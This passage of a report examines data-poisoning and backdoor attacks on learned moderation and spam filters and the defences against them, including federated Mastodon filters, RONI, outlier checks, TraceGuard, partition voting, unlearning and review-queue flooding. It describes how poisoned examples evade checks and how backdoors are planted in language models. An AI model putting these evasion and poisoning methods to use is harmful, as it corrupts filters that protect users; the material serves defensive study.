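An optional feature of FedMod might make this harder. To save time, a server can first shortlist the five other servers whose users its own members follow most, then compare hashtags only with those. This cut the number of comparisons by 90% and lowered the scores by 1% to 3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. An attacker would then also need followers on the target server, which fake accounts could provide unless the server's administrators noticed them.

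### The dispute about realistic attackers

Experiments on untargeted attacks, which aim to make a model worse at everything, have usually assumed that the attacker controls 20% to 50% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that this is unrealistic. Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning to predict the next word, has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would mean controlling about 250 million phones. Anyone with that much access could make more money by stealing passwords. The researchers consider control of up to 0.1% of participants realistic for data poisoning, and up to 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the devices.

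A large system also picks only a few participants for each round. If 0.01% of all participants are hostile and the coordinator picks 50 at random, a hostile participant takes part in about one round in 200, which is two or three rounds out of 500.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested such attacks on images and shopping records with up to 34,000 participants. With clipping or another robust rule, attacks at these realistic levels lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point. They concluded that clipping is enough and that more elaborate rules may not be worth the extra resources. Plain averaging also resisted the attacks fairly well, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for model poisoning on handwritten characters. Its introduction implies a loss of ten points, while its results section reports about two.

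Their measure can also understate the damage, because it uses the highest accuracy that the model reached in any round. A model ruined near the end of training could still score well. This is reasonable only if the operator tests every version and keeps the best one. More importantly for moderation, they tested only untargeted attacks, which aim to lower a model's overall accuracy. Someone who wants a filter to pass one slogan doesn't need to do that. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single hostile participant always got one chosen item misclassified under plain averaging. They also acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite leading defences.

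Chen and colleagues tested backdoors under more realistic conditions than usual. They simulated 100 participants, 1% to 10% of them hostile, with uneven data and unreliable connections, and chose ten at random for each round. With random selection, an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to have at least four hostile participants in nearly every round, as some earlier experiments assumed. Several attacks that had looked strong in idealised tests became weak or unstable, especially on tabular data. But several still worked well on film reviews and news articles, and the strongest did comparatively little harm to ordinary accuracy. Many moderation filters judge text, so the objection that backdoors are weak in realistic conditions applies less to them than to federated learning in general. The simulations used plain averaging with no defence.

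Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences. The table gives their results for handwritten digits when participants sent an update after each training step. The first figure in each cell is for data spread evenly among the participants, and the second is for data spread unevenly.

| Rule | Accuracy under untargeted attacks | Success of targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71% → 47% | 78% → 63% |
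| Clipping | 83% → 62% | 78% → 65% |
| Median | 92% → 52% | 21% → 39% |
| Krum | 70% → 46% | 12% → 39% |
| FLTrust | 95% → 88% | 20% → 20% |

Clipping made untargeted attacks less damaging, as Shejwalkar and colleagues would expect, but did nothing to stop targeted ones. Krum helped against targeted attacks but not untargeted ones. Every rule in the table was worse at resisting untargeted attacks when the data were uneven. The difficulty of learning from uneven data explains little of this, since average accuracy across the defences fell only from 97% to 94% without an attack. Malicious updates are harder to distinguish when honest updates differ more from one another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for uneven data. FLTrust came closest, but the benchmark gave its coordinator clean data resembling the participants' data, which a coordinator of servers with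 many dialects might not have.

Bucketing, a defence designed for uneven data, did worst. It averages random groups of updates before applying a robust rule such as Krum, so that an unusual honest update stands out less. Under untargeted attacks, models trained with it averaged only 39% accuracy on digits and 41% on photographs.

The benchmark does not refute the objection about large systems, because it used conditions that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider unrealistic for phones. Every participant took part in every round, and in the test that varied the number of attackers, between 10% and 48% of the participants were hostile. Shejwalkar and colleagues have a good case that an attacker would struggle to cause general damage to a filter trained on millions of phones, but they have not shown that such a filter would resist a targeted attack.

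### A federation of a few servers

The numerical part of the objection cannot apply to a small group. One hostile participant among ten is 10%, and one among FedMod's three is 33%. A hostile share of 0.1% is possible only with at least 1,000 participants. Random selection doesn't help either, because every member of a small federation usually takes part in every round. *XFED* (2026) tested attacks on a small federation and on one with 10,000 participants, and its main attack grew stronger in both as the hostile share rose from 1% to 30%.

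Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that model poisoning is not a practical threat to small federations of organisations such as banks and hospitals, because these organisations sign contracts, employ professionals to maintain their software, and risk prosecution if they cheat. They also simulated 50 organisations with some hostile customers, and found that the customers' poisoned data had no effect on overall accuracy, even with plain averaging. This is reassuring for a few large email providers that train a spam filter together, at least about untargeted attacks.

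It is much less reassuring for Mastodon. Anyone can set up one or more servers, volunteers maintain many of them, and no contract binds the servers to one another. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that an operator has already dealt with fake participants, which a network open to everyone may be unable to do. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) cites an example in which two fake participants were enough to drastically corrupt a shared model.

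Small groups also have fewer defences to choose from. To withstand one hostile member, the median needs at least three participants, Krum five, and Bulyan, a stricter rule built on Krum, seven. Another rule, FoolsGold, reduces the weight of participants whose updates are suspiciously similar, since fake participants often behave alike. It performed poorly against small numbers of attackers in the tests by *XFED*. It could also penalise honest servers that resemble each other, which are the ones FedMod pairs.

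Administrators could instead admit only servers whose operators they know, and require an existing member to vouch for each new one. This would restore part of the argument about contracts, although someone could still break into a trusted member's server. Each administrator could also test the averaged model on posts that only they have labelled, and go back to their local model if the averaged one did worse. This test would have caught the damage when half of the servers in the FedMod study reversed their labels. But it would be much less likely to catch a targeted attack, because a random sample of 128 posts would contain only about ten harmful ones, and perhaps none of the kind the attacker had chosen.

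## Checking training data and new versions of a filter

Unlike a federation, an operator that holds all its own training data can examine each example before training on it, divide the examples among several models, and delete an attacker's contributions once it finds them.

### Testing each message before training

One way to recognise a harmful training example is to train on it and measure the result. Nelson and colleagues proposed this check, called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), alongside their attacks on SpamBayes. The operator draws 20 messages from its existing mail as a training set T and another 50 as a validation set V. It trains one filter on T and another on T plus the new message Q, then compares them:

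impact(Q) = correct verdicts on V without Q − correct verdicts on V with Q

The operator averages the impact over five random draws and rejects the message if the average is too high. One message added to a training set of only 20 is about 5% of the data, so its effect is visible. The effect of one message among 10,000 would be very hard to measure.

In the test, training on any one of the dictionary attack messages reduced the filter's correct verdicts on legitimate mail by at least 6.8, and none of 120 ordinary spam messages lowered them by more than 4.4. Rejecting messages above any limit between those two numbers would have caught every attack message and kept all the ordinary spam. About 25 of the 50 validation messages were legitimate, so even an ordinary spam message could make the small filter misjudge 18% of them. The test did not include new legitimate messages, so it does not show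 how many of those RONI would reject.

RONI could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam, because a focused attack harms one future message that is not in the validation set. If one in 1,000 messages is similar to the target, five draws of 50 messages have only a 22% chance of including one. If the filter misclassifies that message, the average impact rises by 0.2 errors per draw, far less than ordinary spam can cause.

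RONI also tests messages one at a time, so it would probably miss an attack in which each message has very little effect. Graham-Cumming's 341,700 one-word messages are an extreme example. The validation mail has to be clean, or RONI may reject messages that would have corrected an earlier attack.

### Removing outliers

A cheaper check looks for examples that differ from the rest. The operator converts each message into a list of numbers x, calculates the average μ for each label y, and discards the messages farthest from their own average, such as the most distant 5%:

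distance(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖

Other versions measure how far an example is from its nearest neighbours, or train a first model on all the data and discard the examples it fits worst. These checks stop many attacks that weren't designed to evade them, but an attacker who expects them can choose examples that pass.

Six identical messages will all pass a check that measures the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, because each has five neighbours at distance zero. If the check measures the distance from the average, an attacker can search for the most harmful example within the permitted distance. To get past a check for examples that the filter fits poorly, the attacker picks a bad filter that fits the clean training data fairly well, then plants examples that agree with it. As training moves the real filter towards the bad one, the planted examples fit better and look normal.

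On a public collection of Enron email, attacks of this kind raised the error rate of a linear spam filter from 3% to 24% with only 3% poisoned data. On film reviews, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%. None of five common checks prevented the damage, even though the operator removed 5% of the examples with each label.

The attacker in these experiments knew the training data, the type of filter and the test messages used to measure its accuracy. An attacker without the test messages still raised the spam filter's error rate to 19%. A check for badly fitting examples prevented much more of the damage when the operator trained the filter differently from how the attacker expected. The planted examples were lists of word counts, not readable messages, and a person might have disagreed with their labels. A real spammer would therefore find the attack harder, but a dataset that passes an outlier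 check may still contain poisoned examples.

### Looking for shared patterns

A backdoor needs many examples that teach the same association, and a defender can search for that repetition. *BFClass* (Li, Mekala and colleagues, 2021) does this for text classifiers. It uses a language model to pick out the word that looks most out of place in each training example, then keeps the words strongly associated with one label as possible triggers. It removes an example if deleting the suspected trigger changes the label the poisoned classifier assigns. In its tests, BFClass found every trigger and removed 95% of the poisoned examples with few false alarms. A backdoor that depends on writing style might escape detection because it has no single trigger word.

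*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to collections of images with captions or other text. The software ranks the examples by six measures, such as how often a phrase recurs and whether examples with similar images also have similar text. It then looks for examples that rank near the top on several measures, and uses the phrases they share to find others. The operator does not need to know the trigger or the poisoning rate, or to train the final model first.

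Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In models trained on the remaining data, 13 of the attacks succeeded no more than 1% of the time. But in one case, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned examples and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time, about as often as before.

TraceGuard also had trouble with small amounts of poison. It missed one attack's poisoned examples at all four poisoning rates tested below 5%, the realistic range for a large platform. An attacker who knew how the software worked could sometimes evade it by varying the wording. In one test, two alternative phrasings reduced the share of poison removed from 100% to 13%, and the attack's success rate rose from about 1.5% to 16.5%.

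On data with no poison, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the examples from single sources and 20% from a mixture of sources. Its developers warn that removal rates may differ between sources and that removal does not prove bad intent. They did not test it on moderation data, where a small community's shared slang might look like a suspicious pattern.

Searching training data for the unwanted behaviour can fail completely. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made language models learn a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. They planted texts that affected the model's parameters in a similar way to training on the secret. These texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and the models performed about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. The method was meant to help dataset owners detect unauthorised use,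 but an attacker could use the same principle. The attacker would need to know the model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens. An optimiser chose the planted tokens, so the texts may not have read like normal writing, and a fluency check might remove some of them.

### Dividing the data among many models

Another approach is to accept that some poison will get in and limit the effect of each poisoned example. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each part, and combine the models' predictions by vote. They assign each example to a part using a hash function, which computes a number from that example alone, so planting a new example cannot move any of the others. They also fix the order of the examples and the random choices made in training, so that a model changes only if its own data change.

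Suppose 100 models judge a post, and 70 vote to block it while 30 vote to pass it. A planted example enters the training data of one model, so at worst it changes one vote. That takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, which reduces the lead by two. After 19 planted examples, the result is at worst 51 to 49 and the filter still blocks the post. A twentieth could produce a tie. In general, the number of planted examples that a decision can withstand is at least

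r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winning and losing verdicts, t is 1 if a tie would go to the losing verdict and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. In the example, r is (70 − 30 − 1)/2, rounded down to 19. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part and may add the new version to another, so the same vote withstands only nine altered examples.

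This guarantee applies to one decision at a time, unlike a limit on average error. If a company's bid passes by 70 votes to 30, no set of 19 planted messages could have blocked it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors planted through training data, provided that adding the trigger would not fool an unpoisoned filter.

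Decisions with close votes, which often concern borderline posts, get little protection. The operator could send them to human reviewers. The guarantee also applies to wrong verdicts as much as right ones, since it means only that the poison did not change the result.

### What the guarantee costs

Each model learns from only a small part of the data, and adding models makes that part smaller and each model less accurate. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on the CIFAR-10 photographs and on handwritten digits. The third column gives the number of changes the filter could withstand and still classify half of the test images correctly.

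| Data and type of attack | Models | Changes withstood | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, any change | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| Photographs, any change | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| Photographs, any change | 1,000 | None | 44.5% | 23.2% |
| Photographs, labels only | 50 | 25 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| Photographs, labels only | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% |
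| Digits, any change | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |

The results are much better when the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn the general features of the images from the whole collection and use its own part only for the labels. This assumption holds when the attacker files false user reports on other people's posts, but not when the attacker writes the posts, because the shared collection would then contain the attacker's text.

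*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that much of this drawback is unavoidable. The conjecture is that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to judge an item correctly, no method trained on N examples can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. Voting comes within a constant factor of this limit. If a subject takes 1,000 examples to learn, a filter trained on 100,000 could withstand at most about 100 poisoned ones. Splitting the data also leaves each model with few examples of rare subjects. If only 500 of the 100,000 posts are in a minority dialect, each of 100 models is trained on about five of them.

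The attacks described earlier also used more poison than 100 models could withstand. To guarantee a decision against the 101 messages of the dictionary attack, the filter would need a lead of at least 203 votes, which requires at least 203 models. The operator would have to run all the models on every post, unless it reserved the vote for a few important decisions.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, reduced the number of models needed. The usual guarantee assumes that one false label can change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. They instead calculated how many labels an attacker would have to change to flip each model, and then the fewest changes that would alter the overall result. If each model in the 70-to-30 example needed at least five false labels, changing the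 result would take at least 100. On CIFAR-10, the new calculation guaranteed resistance to up to 26.5% more false labels with ten models than the old one did with 1,000. The calculation covers only changed labels, and the main results are for an idealised network of infinite width.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapted voting to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. In practical tests, this method reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. They describe the time needed to run the models as an open challenge. Voting is simpler for a guard model that answers only "yes" or "no" than for one that writes several sentences, because each word in a longer answer depends on the words before it.

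The guarantee can fail if the models share something the attacker controls. If an operator fine-tunes 100 copies of the same downloaded model, a backdoor in the original weights could change all 100 votes. Many small variations of one message can also spread across the parts, although exact copies all go to the same part. An operator could assign data by account instead of by message, so that each account affects only one vote. The 70-to-30 decision would then withstand 19 malicious accounts, however many messages they sent. This would complement a limit on each account's contributions.

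### Comparing a new version with the old one

Before releasing a retrained filter, the operator can run it on the same traffic as the current version without acting on its output, which Bursztein calls a dark launch. He also suggests testing the new version on past traffic, or using it for a small fraction of real cases, though mistakes in those cases would affect users.

The operator can start the comparison without labels by looking at the posts on which the two versions disagree. Suppose the new version changes the verdicts on 3,000 of a day's million posts, including 200 harmless posts about one company. A random sample of 300 from the full million would probably include none of those 200, but 300 drawn at random from the posts with changed verdicts would include about 20, enough for a reviewer to notice the pattern.

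Comparing a new version with the previous one works only if the previous version was sound. If both were trained on the same poisoned data, they may give the same wrong verdict, and slow drift may change few verdicts each week. Also comparing the new version with a much older one would reveal more of the drift, but it would show many legitimate changes too. A backdoor remains hidden if nobody has yet posted content containing the attacker's chosen feature, and searching a language model for triggers has the limits described earlier.

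### A protected reference set

A reference set is a protected collection of labelled examples used as a test that every new version of a filter must pass. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that represents what the filter has to classify. The training process should never be able to add examples to the set, and the labels should not come from user reports or the filter's own decisions.

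The test set needs separate pass marks for harmless and prohibited posts from each group or on each subject that an attacker might target. Each pass mark should be a fixed score, unlike Sangfor's limit on how far the score can fall from the last version. The operator also has to add new kinds of content, or a filter could pass the test but fail on current threats. Outsiders could use these additions to influence the test, so trusted reviewers should label them and the operator should keep the older examples.

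Nelson and colleagues' second defence shows why the test must count every kind of mistake. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as legitimate mail, so they reasoned that new thresholds might still separate the two. They trained SpamBayes on half of the training set, scored the other half, and calculated for each possible threshold t

g(t) = spam below t / (spam below t + legitimate mail above t)

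One version set the lower threshold where g was 0.05 and the upper one where it was 0.95. At the upper threshold, 19 spam messages scored too low for every legitimate message that scored too high. With these thresholds, the attack sent no legitimate mail to the spam folder, and SpamBayes marked only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But the filter marked almost all the spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training set.

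This repair would have passed a test that counted only blocked legitimate mail, although users would have had to sort nearly all the spam themselves. On a platform with human reviewers, the same change would send most prohibited posts to the review queue.

### Returning to an earlier version

If an attack gets through, the operator first has to limit the harm. Bursztein advises preparing a way to delay or stop the filter's processing while staff investigate, and deciding in advance whom to call. Returning to an earlier version is often the fastest repair, but that version must predate the poisoning. It will also lack everything the filter has learned since, so spammers may succeed with campaigns that the newer version blocked. Fixed rules could block some of those campaigns until a clean new version is ready.

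To choose the right version, the operator needs records of where each training example came from, when it arrived, who or what labelled it, and which versions trained on it. Staff who identify one malicious account can then find everything else it contributed. The records should also show which labels came from the filter itself. If poison entered version 12 and staff discovered it in version 20, every label from versions 12 to 20 is suspect, even on posts the attacker never touched.

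Tracing a bad decision back to the training examples that caused it is unreliable without such records. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a decision, much as TracIn did in the misogyny study. Li, Li and colleagues found in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* that even the most advanced influence functions could not reliably link a poisoned decision to the examples responsible.

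### Retraining and unlearning

Retraining from a clean starting point without any of the poison removes its effects, but finding all of the poison is difficult. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poisoned examples the operator misses can put the backdoor into the new model. In experiments on image classifiers, an attacker altered 1% of the training data, and retraining failed to remove the damage even when the operator had found 80% of the altered examples. The results on language models may explain why. If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor and an attacker has planted 1,000, an operator who finds 700 still leaves 300, which is enough to create the backdoor again.

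Voting reduces the amount of retraining, because the operator has to retrain only the models that trained on the poison. If 40 known poisoned examples fell at random among 100 parts of the training data, the operator would have to retrain about 33 of the 100 models.

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen examples without full retraining. One method, gradient ascent, adds the gradient of a poisoned example's loss to the model's weights, where ordinary training would subtract it. The model then fits that example worse, but may also lose some of what it learned from clean data.

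Evidence on whether unlearning removes poison is mostly discouraging. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) tested existing methods in the easiest case, where the operator already knows which examples are poisoned. The methods often failed to remove the poison's effects across several types of attack and model. The researchers concluded that unlearning was not yet "ready for prime time" and offered limited benefit over retraining. *Position* (2026) considers poison an especially informative test of unlearning, because a model can stop repeating a deleted text while keeping the behaviour learned from that text.

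*MUBox* (2025) also assumed that the operator had identified the poison and found that success varied greatly with the attack and its setting. One method failed to preserve an image classifier's accuracy once the number of false labels to remove rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

Some newer results for unlearning are better. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tested nine text summarisation models in which 10% of the training data was poisoned. The poison made the models copy more of the original text instead of rephrasing it, and gradient ascent, an unlearning method, largely reversed the change. Full retraining recovered all the lost performance and took 18 minutes, so an operator with models of that size would have little reason to use unlearning instead. Unlearning would save more time on a large guard model, but these tests did not include one.

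Other unlearning methods are designed for operators who have found only part of the poison. Schoepf and Foster's method reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the earlier method it builds on. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that outperformed others on image data when the operator had identified only 10% of the bad examples. Unlearning could therefore serve as a stopgap while a clean model trains, but neither method has comparable evidence on moderation filters.

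Deleting training data can help an attacker. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attack in which someone plants a weak backdoor and later asks the operator to delete certain other training examples. Deleting them strengthens the backdoor. Privacy laws may require a platform to grant such requests, so a filter needs the same tests after a deletion as after any other training.

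Repairing a filter also does not reverse the decisions that the poisoned version made. The operator has to run the repaired filter on the content that the poisoned one had judged, restore posts and messages that were wrongly blocked, and look for prohibited ones that are still visible. Some harm will remain, for example when a company's blocked bid reaches the customer only after the deadline.

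## Which decisions to keep out of the learned component

Repairs come too late for some victims, so an operator also has to decide in advance what a learned filter may do on its own. The argument for keeping some decisions away from the filter runs as follows:

1. Outsiders can influence a component that learns from data they write.
2. Tests cannot rule out narrow planted errors.
3. Some errors are grave or hard to reverse.
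4. Decisions that could lead to such errors therefore need a safeguard that does not depend on the same data.

Platforms can accept this argument and still use learned filters. Even for the most serious decisions, a filter can help find the content that needs attention.

### How well the premises hold

Experiments strongly support the claim that outsiders can influence a filter, but there is less evidence from live systems. False "not spam" votes led to mislabelled spam at one large webmail provider, while the published account of the attempts on Gmail reports no success. A filter that learns only from examples written by the operator's staff is harder for outsiders to influence than one that learns from user reports. But no operator can remove outside influence completely, because a filter needs examples of new abuse, and outsiders write that abuse.

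Tests can rule out some planted errors. If a filter correctly judges 300 random posts of one kind, the operator can be about 95% confident that its error rate on that kind is below 1%, because a filter that made mistakes 1% of the time would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But the operator has to think of the right kind of post, and an attacker can choose a subject or trigger that nobody would test. Voting among separately trained models protects a decision against up to a known number of planted examples without any test, but it requires training and running several models, so it is practical for only a few decisions.

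How grave an error is depends on what the operator can restore afterwards.

| Error | What the operator can do later | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a harmless post for an hour | Show it again | A short delay |
| Sending a company's bid to the spam folder | Deliver it | A missed deadline |
| Disabling an innocent person's account | Restore it | Lost income or contacts |
| Reporting an innocent person to the police | Withdraw the report | An investigation or arrest |
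| Leaving a serious threat online | Remove it | Harm to the person threatened |

In the final text from the Council of the European Union, Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies that host users' content to promptly inform the authorities if they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. A filter for violent threats can therefore do serious harm through false positives as well as false negatives, because a false positive could lead to a police report.

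The conclusion depends on the safeguard being independent. Gmail's reputation scores and learned rules, for instance, were not independent because both drew on users' reports. A reference set that outsiders cannot change is independent, but it only helps before a new version is released. It can't stop the released version from making a wrong decision about a new post.

### What a fully poisoned classifier could do

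One way to compare designs is to assume the worst, which is that an attacker controls every verdict the classifier gives.

| What the classifier may do | Worst false negatives | Worst false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | All prohibited content gets through | All acceptable content disappears |
| Add blocks, but not lift those of fixed rules | Everything the fixed rules miss gets through | All acceptable content disappears |
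| Only send items to reviewers | Everything that reaches reviewers by no other route stays online | None unless a reviewer errs, but the queue may overflow |
| Only propose changes that others approve | None unless an approver accepts a bad change | None unless an approver accepts a bad change |

Fixed rules that block content regardless of the classifier's output protect only against false negatives. An operator who also wants to prevent false positives needs a second set of fixed rules, such as a list of business partners whose authenticated mail always reaches the inbox. However, a spammer who hijacks a partner's account will also reach the inbox. As a compromise, the operator can let the classifier send partners' mail to a reviewer but not block it.

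A fixed component helps only if nothing learned can overrule it. LiSA's base model never changes, but the rules that LiSA derives from user reports can overrule it, so the base model does not guarantee a minimum level of protection.

If the classifier can only send posts to reviewers, no post disappears without a person's decision. An attacker can still protect prohibited posts by causing the classifier to give them low scores, so user reports and random samples have to reach the reviewers without passing through the classifier. This design also leaves posts online until someone reviews them, which may be unacceptable for a video of a violent attack in progress.

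A learned component that only proposes changes has the least power, but it cannot replace a filter, because something else still has to judge each post as it arrives.

### Persona Guardrail

Uber uses an approval process of this kind for the filter around its customer-facing AI agents. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter, which checks each user's request before it reaches the agent and each answer before it reaches the user. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads written lists of what the agent may and may not do, then returns a single token meaning "allow" or "block". For example, the lists for a travel agent might permit hotel bookings and forbid changes to another customer's booking.

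The system adapts through changes to these lists instead of retraining the model. Mistakes, new attacks and new product features can start an investigation, but they never change the active lists automatically. A change goes through several steps:

1. The software divides the examples into one group for finding problems and others for testing solutions. It keeps near-copies and variants of the same attack campaign in the same group, and limits how many examples one source can contribute.
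2. A stronger language model labels otherwise unlabelled examples from live traffic without seeing the filter's verdict. Before such examples count in the reported measurements, independent adjudicators check the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree.
3. A separate program, the proposer, groups the errors and suggests new wording in a draft. It cannot change labels, approve its own suggestion or alter the active lists.
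4. The draft has to meet fixed standards on three sets of held-out examples, which cover clear-cut cases, attacks and live traffic.
5. A human reviewer approves or rejects it.
6. The new lists run on live traffic without affecting users, then make real decisions in a limited release, and finally replace the old ones.

An attacker who sends thousands of misleading requests could influence what the proposer suggests, but to change the filter they would also have to get the suggestion past the tests and the human reviewer. The reviewer has a realistic chance of noticing a bad change because it is a change of wording in a readable list, whereas a person can't interpret a change in a model's weights. Keeping a campaign's variants together also prevents the attacker's messages from both prompting a change and confirming that it works.

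In production, the filter wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows less than 2% of those it should block, according to Pal and colleagues. They did not test poisoning, and they assume that nobody has tampered with the language model, which still decides alone on every message. If its published weights contained a backdoor, a message with the trigger would get through regardless of what the lists contained, and no approval step would reveal the backdoor. Uber's design therefore protects changes to the filter much better than it protects individual decisions.

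### When the review queue overflows

Human review is a common safeguard, but an attacker can overload it. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, and its filter sends reviewers 800 prohibited posts and 0.1% of the harmless ones, about 1,800 posts in total. The review team can handle 2,000 posts a day. If poisoning raises the false positive rate to 1%, the filter sends the team about 10,000 harmless posts a day.

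| | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts sent to reviewers | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Prohibited posts sent to reviewers | 800 | 800 |
| Prohibited posts as a share of the queue | 44% | 7% |
| Prohibited posts reviewed that day, in random order | 800 | about 150 |
| Posts left over at the end of the day | 0 | 8,800 |

The filter's overall accuracy has fallen by only about 0.9 percentage points, and it still detects every prohibited post it detected before, but reviewers now reach fewer than one in five of those posts on the first day.

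This attack is easy to notice because the queue is suddenly six times as long, but recovering from it is harder. After a week, 61,600 posts are waiting. Once the operator restores the old filter, the team can spare only 200 reviews a day, so clearing the backlog would take about 308 days. Running the restored filter on the backlog would reduce it to about 10,300 posts, or 51 days of spare capacity. If the operator instead restores the old filter after one day and runs it on the backlog, about 1,500 posts remain, which the team can review in about a week.

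The team could try to review everything, but each post would then get less than a fifth of the usual time. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that false alarms increase the mental load on staff, distract them and can lead to further human error. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this guidance with Australian and other partner agencies for a different setting, systems that control physical processes, such as those in dams and water treatment plants. The agencies advise operators to know how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real ones. On the invented platform, that ratio rises from 1.25 false alarms per real one to 12.5.

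An operator can limit how much of the queue the classifier fills. For example, it could let the classifier supply at most 1,600 of the 2,000 posts and reserve the other 400 places for user reports and random samples. Each source needs its own limit, because attackers can also file false reports. Many prohibited posts would still wait, since the limits don't add capacity, but a poisoned classifier could no longer shut out every other source.

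### Apple's design for known abuse images

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to detect known child sexual abuse images in its customers' iCloud photo libraries. The plan, which Apple later abandoned, included several independent checks. Apple's threat model explained how each check would limit the effects if the others failed (Apple, 2021).

The customer's device would compute a fingerprint of each photo during upload and compare it with an encrypted list of known images. The fingerprinting method, NeuralHash, used a neural network to give a photo the same fingerprint after resizing or cropping. Apple stressed that NeuralHash was not a classifier and that nobody had trained it on abuse images. It could recognise a copy of a listed image but not judge whether a new image showed abuse.

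Apple's servers could not read any of the results until an account had more than a set number of matches, which Apple expected to be 30 at first. The servers would then compare low-resolution versions of the matching photos with the list again, using a second, independent fingerprint. If that confirmed the matches, Apple's reviewers would look at the photos. Apple would disable the account and report its owner to a child safety organisation only after the reviewers had confirmed abuse.

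In Apple's tests, NeuralHash wrongly matched 3 of 100 million ordinary photos and none of about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. To be cautious, Apple assumed an error rate of one in a million, about 33 times the rate it had measured for ordinary photos. If false matches occur independently, the chance that an innocent account reaches 30 is

P = Σ e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!, summed over all k ≥ 30

Here λ is the number of photos multiplied by the error rate. For a library of a million photos, λ is 1 and P is about 10⁻³³. Apple aimed for a risk below one in a trillion for each account. By this formula, a threshold of 30 would meet that target for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photos.

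This calculation covers only accidental matches. An attacker could alter 30 harmless pictures so that NeuralHash mistook them for listed images, then get them into a victim's library. The tiny probability would not apply because the matches would not be independent. LiSA's confidence formula has the same weakness when one person controls several accounts. Apple added the second fingerprint to reject pictures altered to fool NeuralHash, and the reviewers would see that any that got through were harmless.

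Apple also assumed that the list might be wrong, because a child safety organisation had made a mistake or a government had forced it to add other images. The list would therefore include only fingerprints that at least two organisations, under different governments, had supplied independently. Apple would distribute the same list to all users as part of the operating system and publish a checksum, so that it could not secretly give one person a different list. A corrupted list alone would not get an innocent person reported, because the reviewers had to judge whether the photos showed abuse, not whether they matched the list. A government that corrupted the list would also have to coerce the reviewers, and Apple promised to refuse such requests.

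All these checks protect against false accusations but make false negatives more likely. Suppose three independent checks each wrongly confirm 1% of harmless items and wrongly clear 10% of prohibited ones. If all three must agree, only one harmless item in a million leads to an accusation, but 27% of prohibited items escape (1 − 0.9³). In Apple's design, an account with 20 listed images would escape altogether. If only two organisations supplied fingerprints, either could keep an image off the list by leaving it out, although neither could add one alone. Apple evidently considered a false report worse than a missed one, but an operator that filters for violent threats might reasonably choose the opposite.

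The same document describes a learned classifier that Apple could let act without human review because its mistakes had limited consequences. In Apple's Messages app, a classifier on a child's device would detect sexually explicit images and warn the child before the child viewed or sent one. If the child was under 13 and went ahead after two warnings, it could also notify the parents. A false positive would usually cause only an unnecessary warning. If the parents were notified, the photo would still be on the child's device for them to check.

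### Fixed rules age quickly

Spammers can change their wording within hours, and a list of forbidden things can miss a lot. In tests by Pal and colleagues, a system with only such a list blocked 87.2% of attacks but just 14.5% of requests outside the agent's purpose. With a revised list of permitted purposes instead, it blocked 97.0% of attacks and 93.5% of those requests. A language model interpreted both lists, so the results may not carry over to simple keyword rules. A list of permitted purposes also suits a travel agent better than a social network, where people may discuss too many subjects to list.

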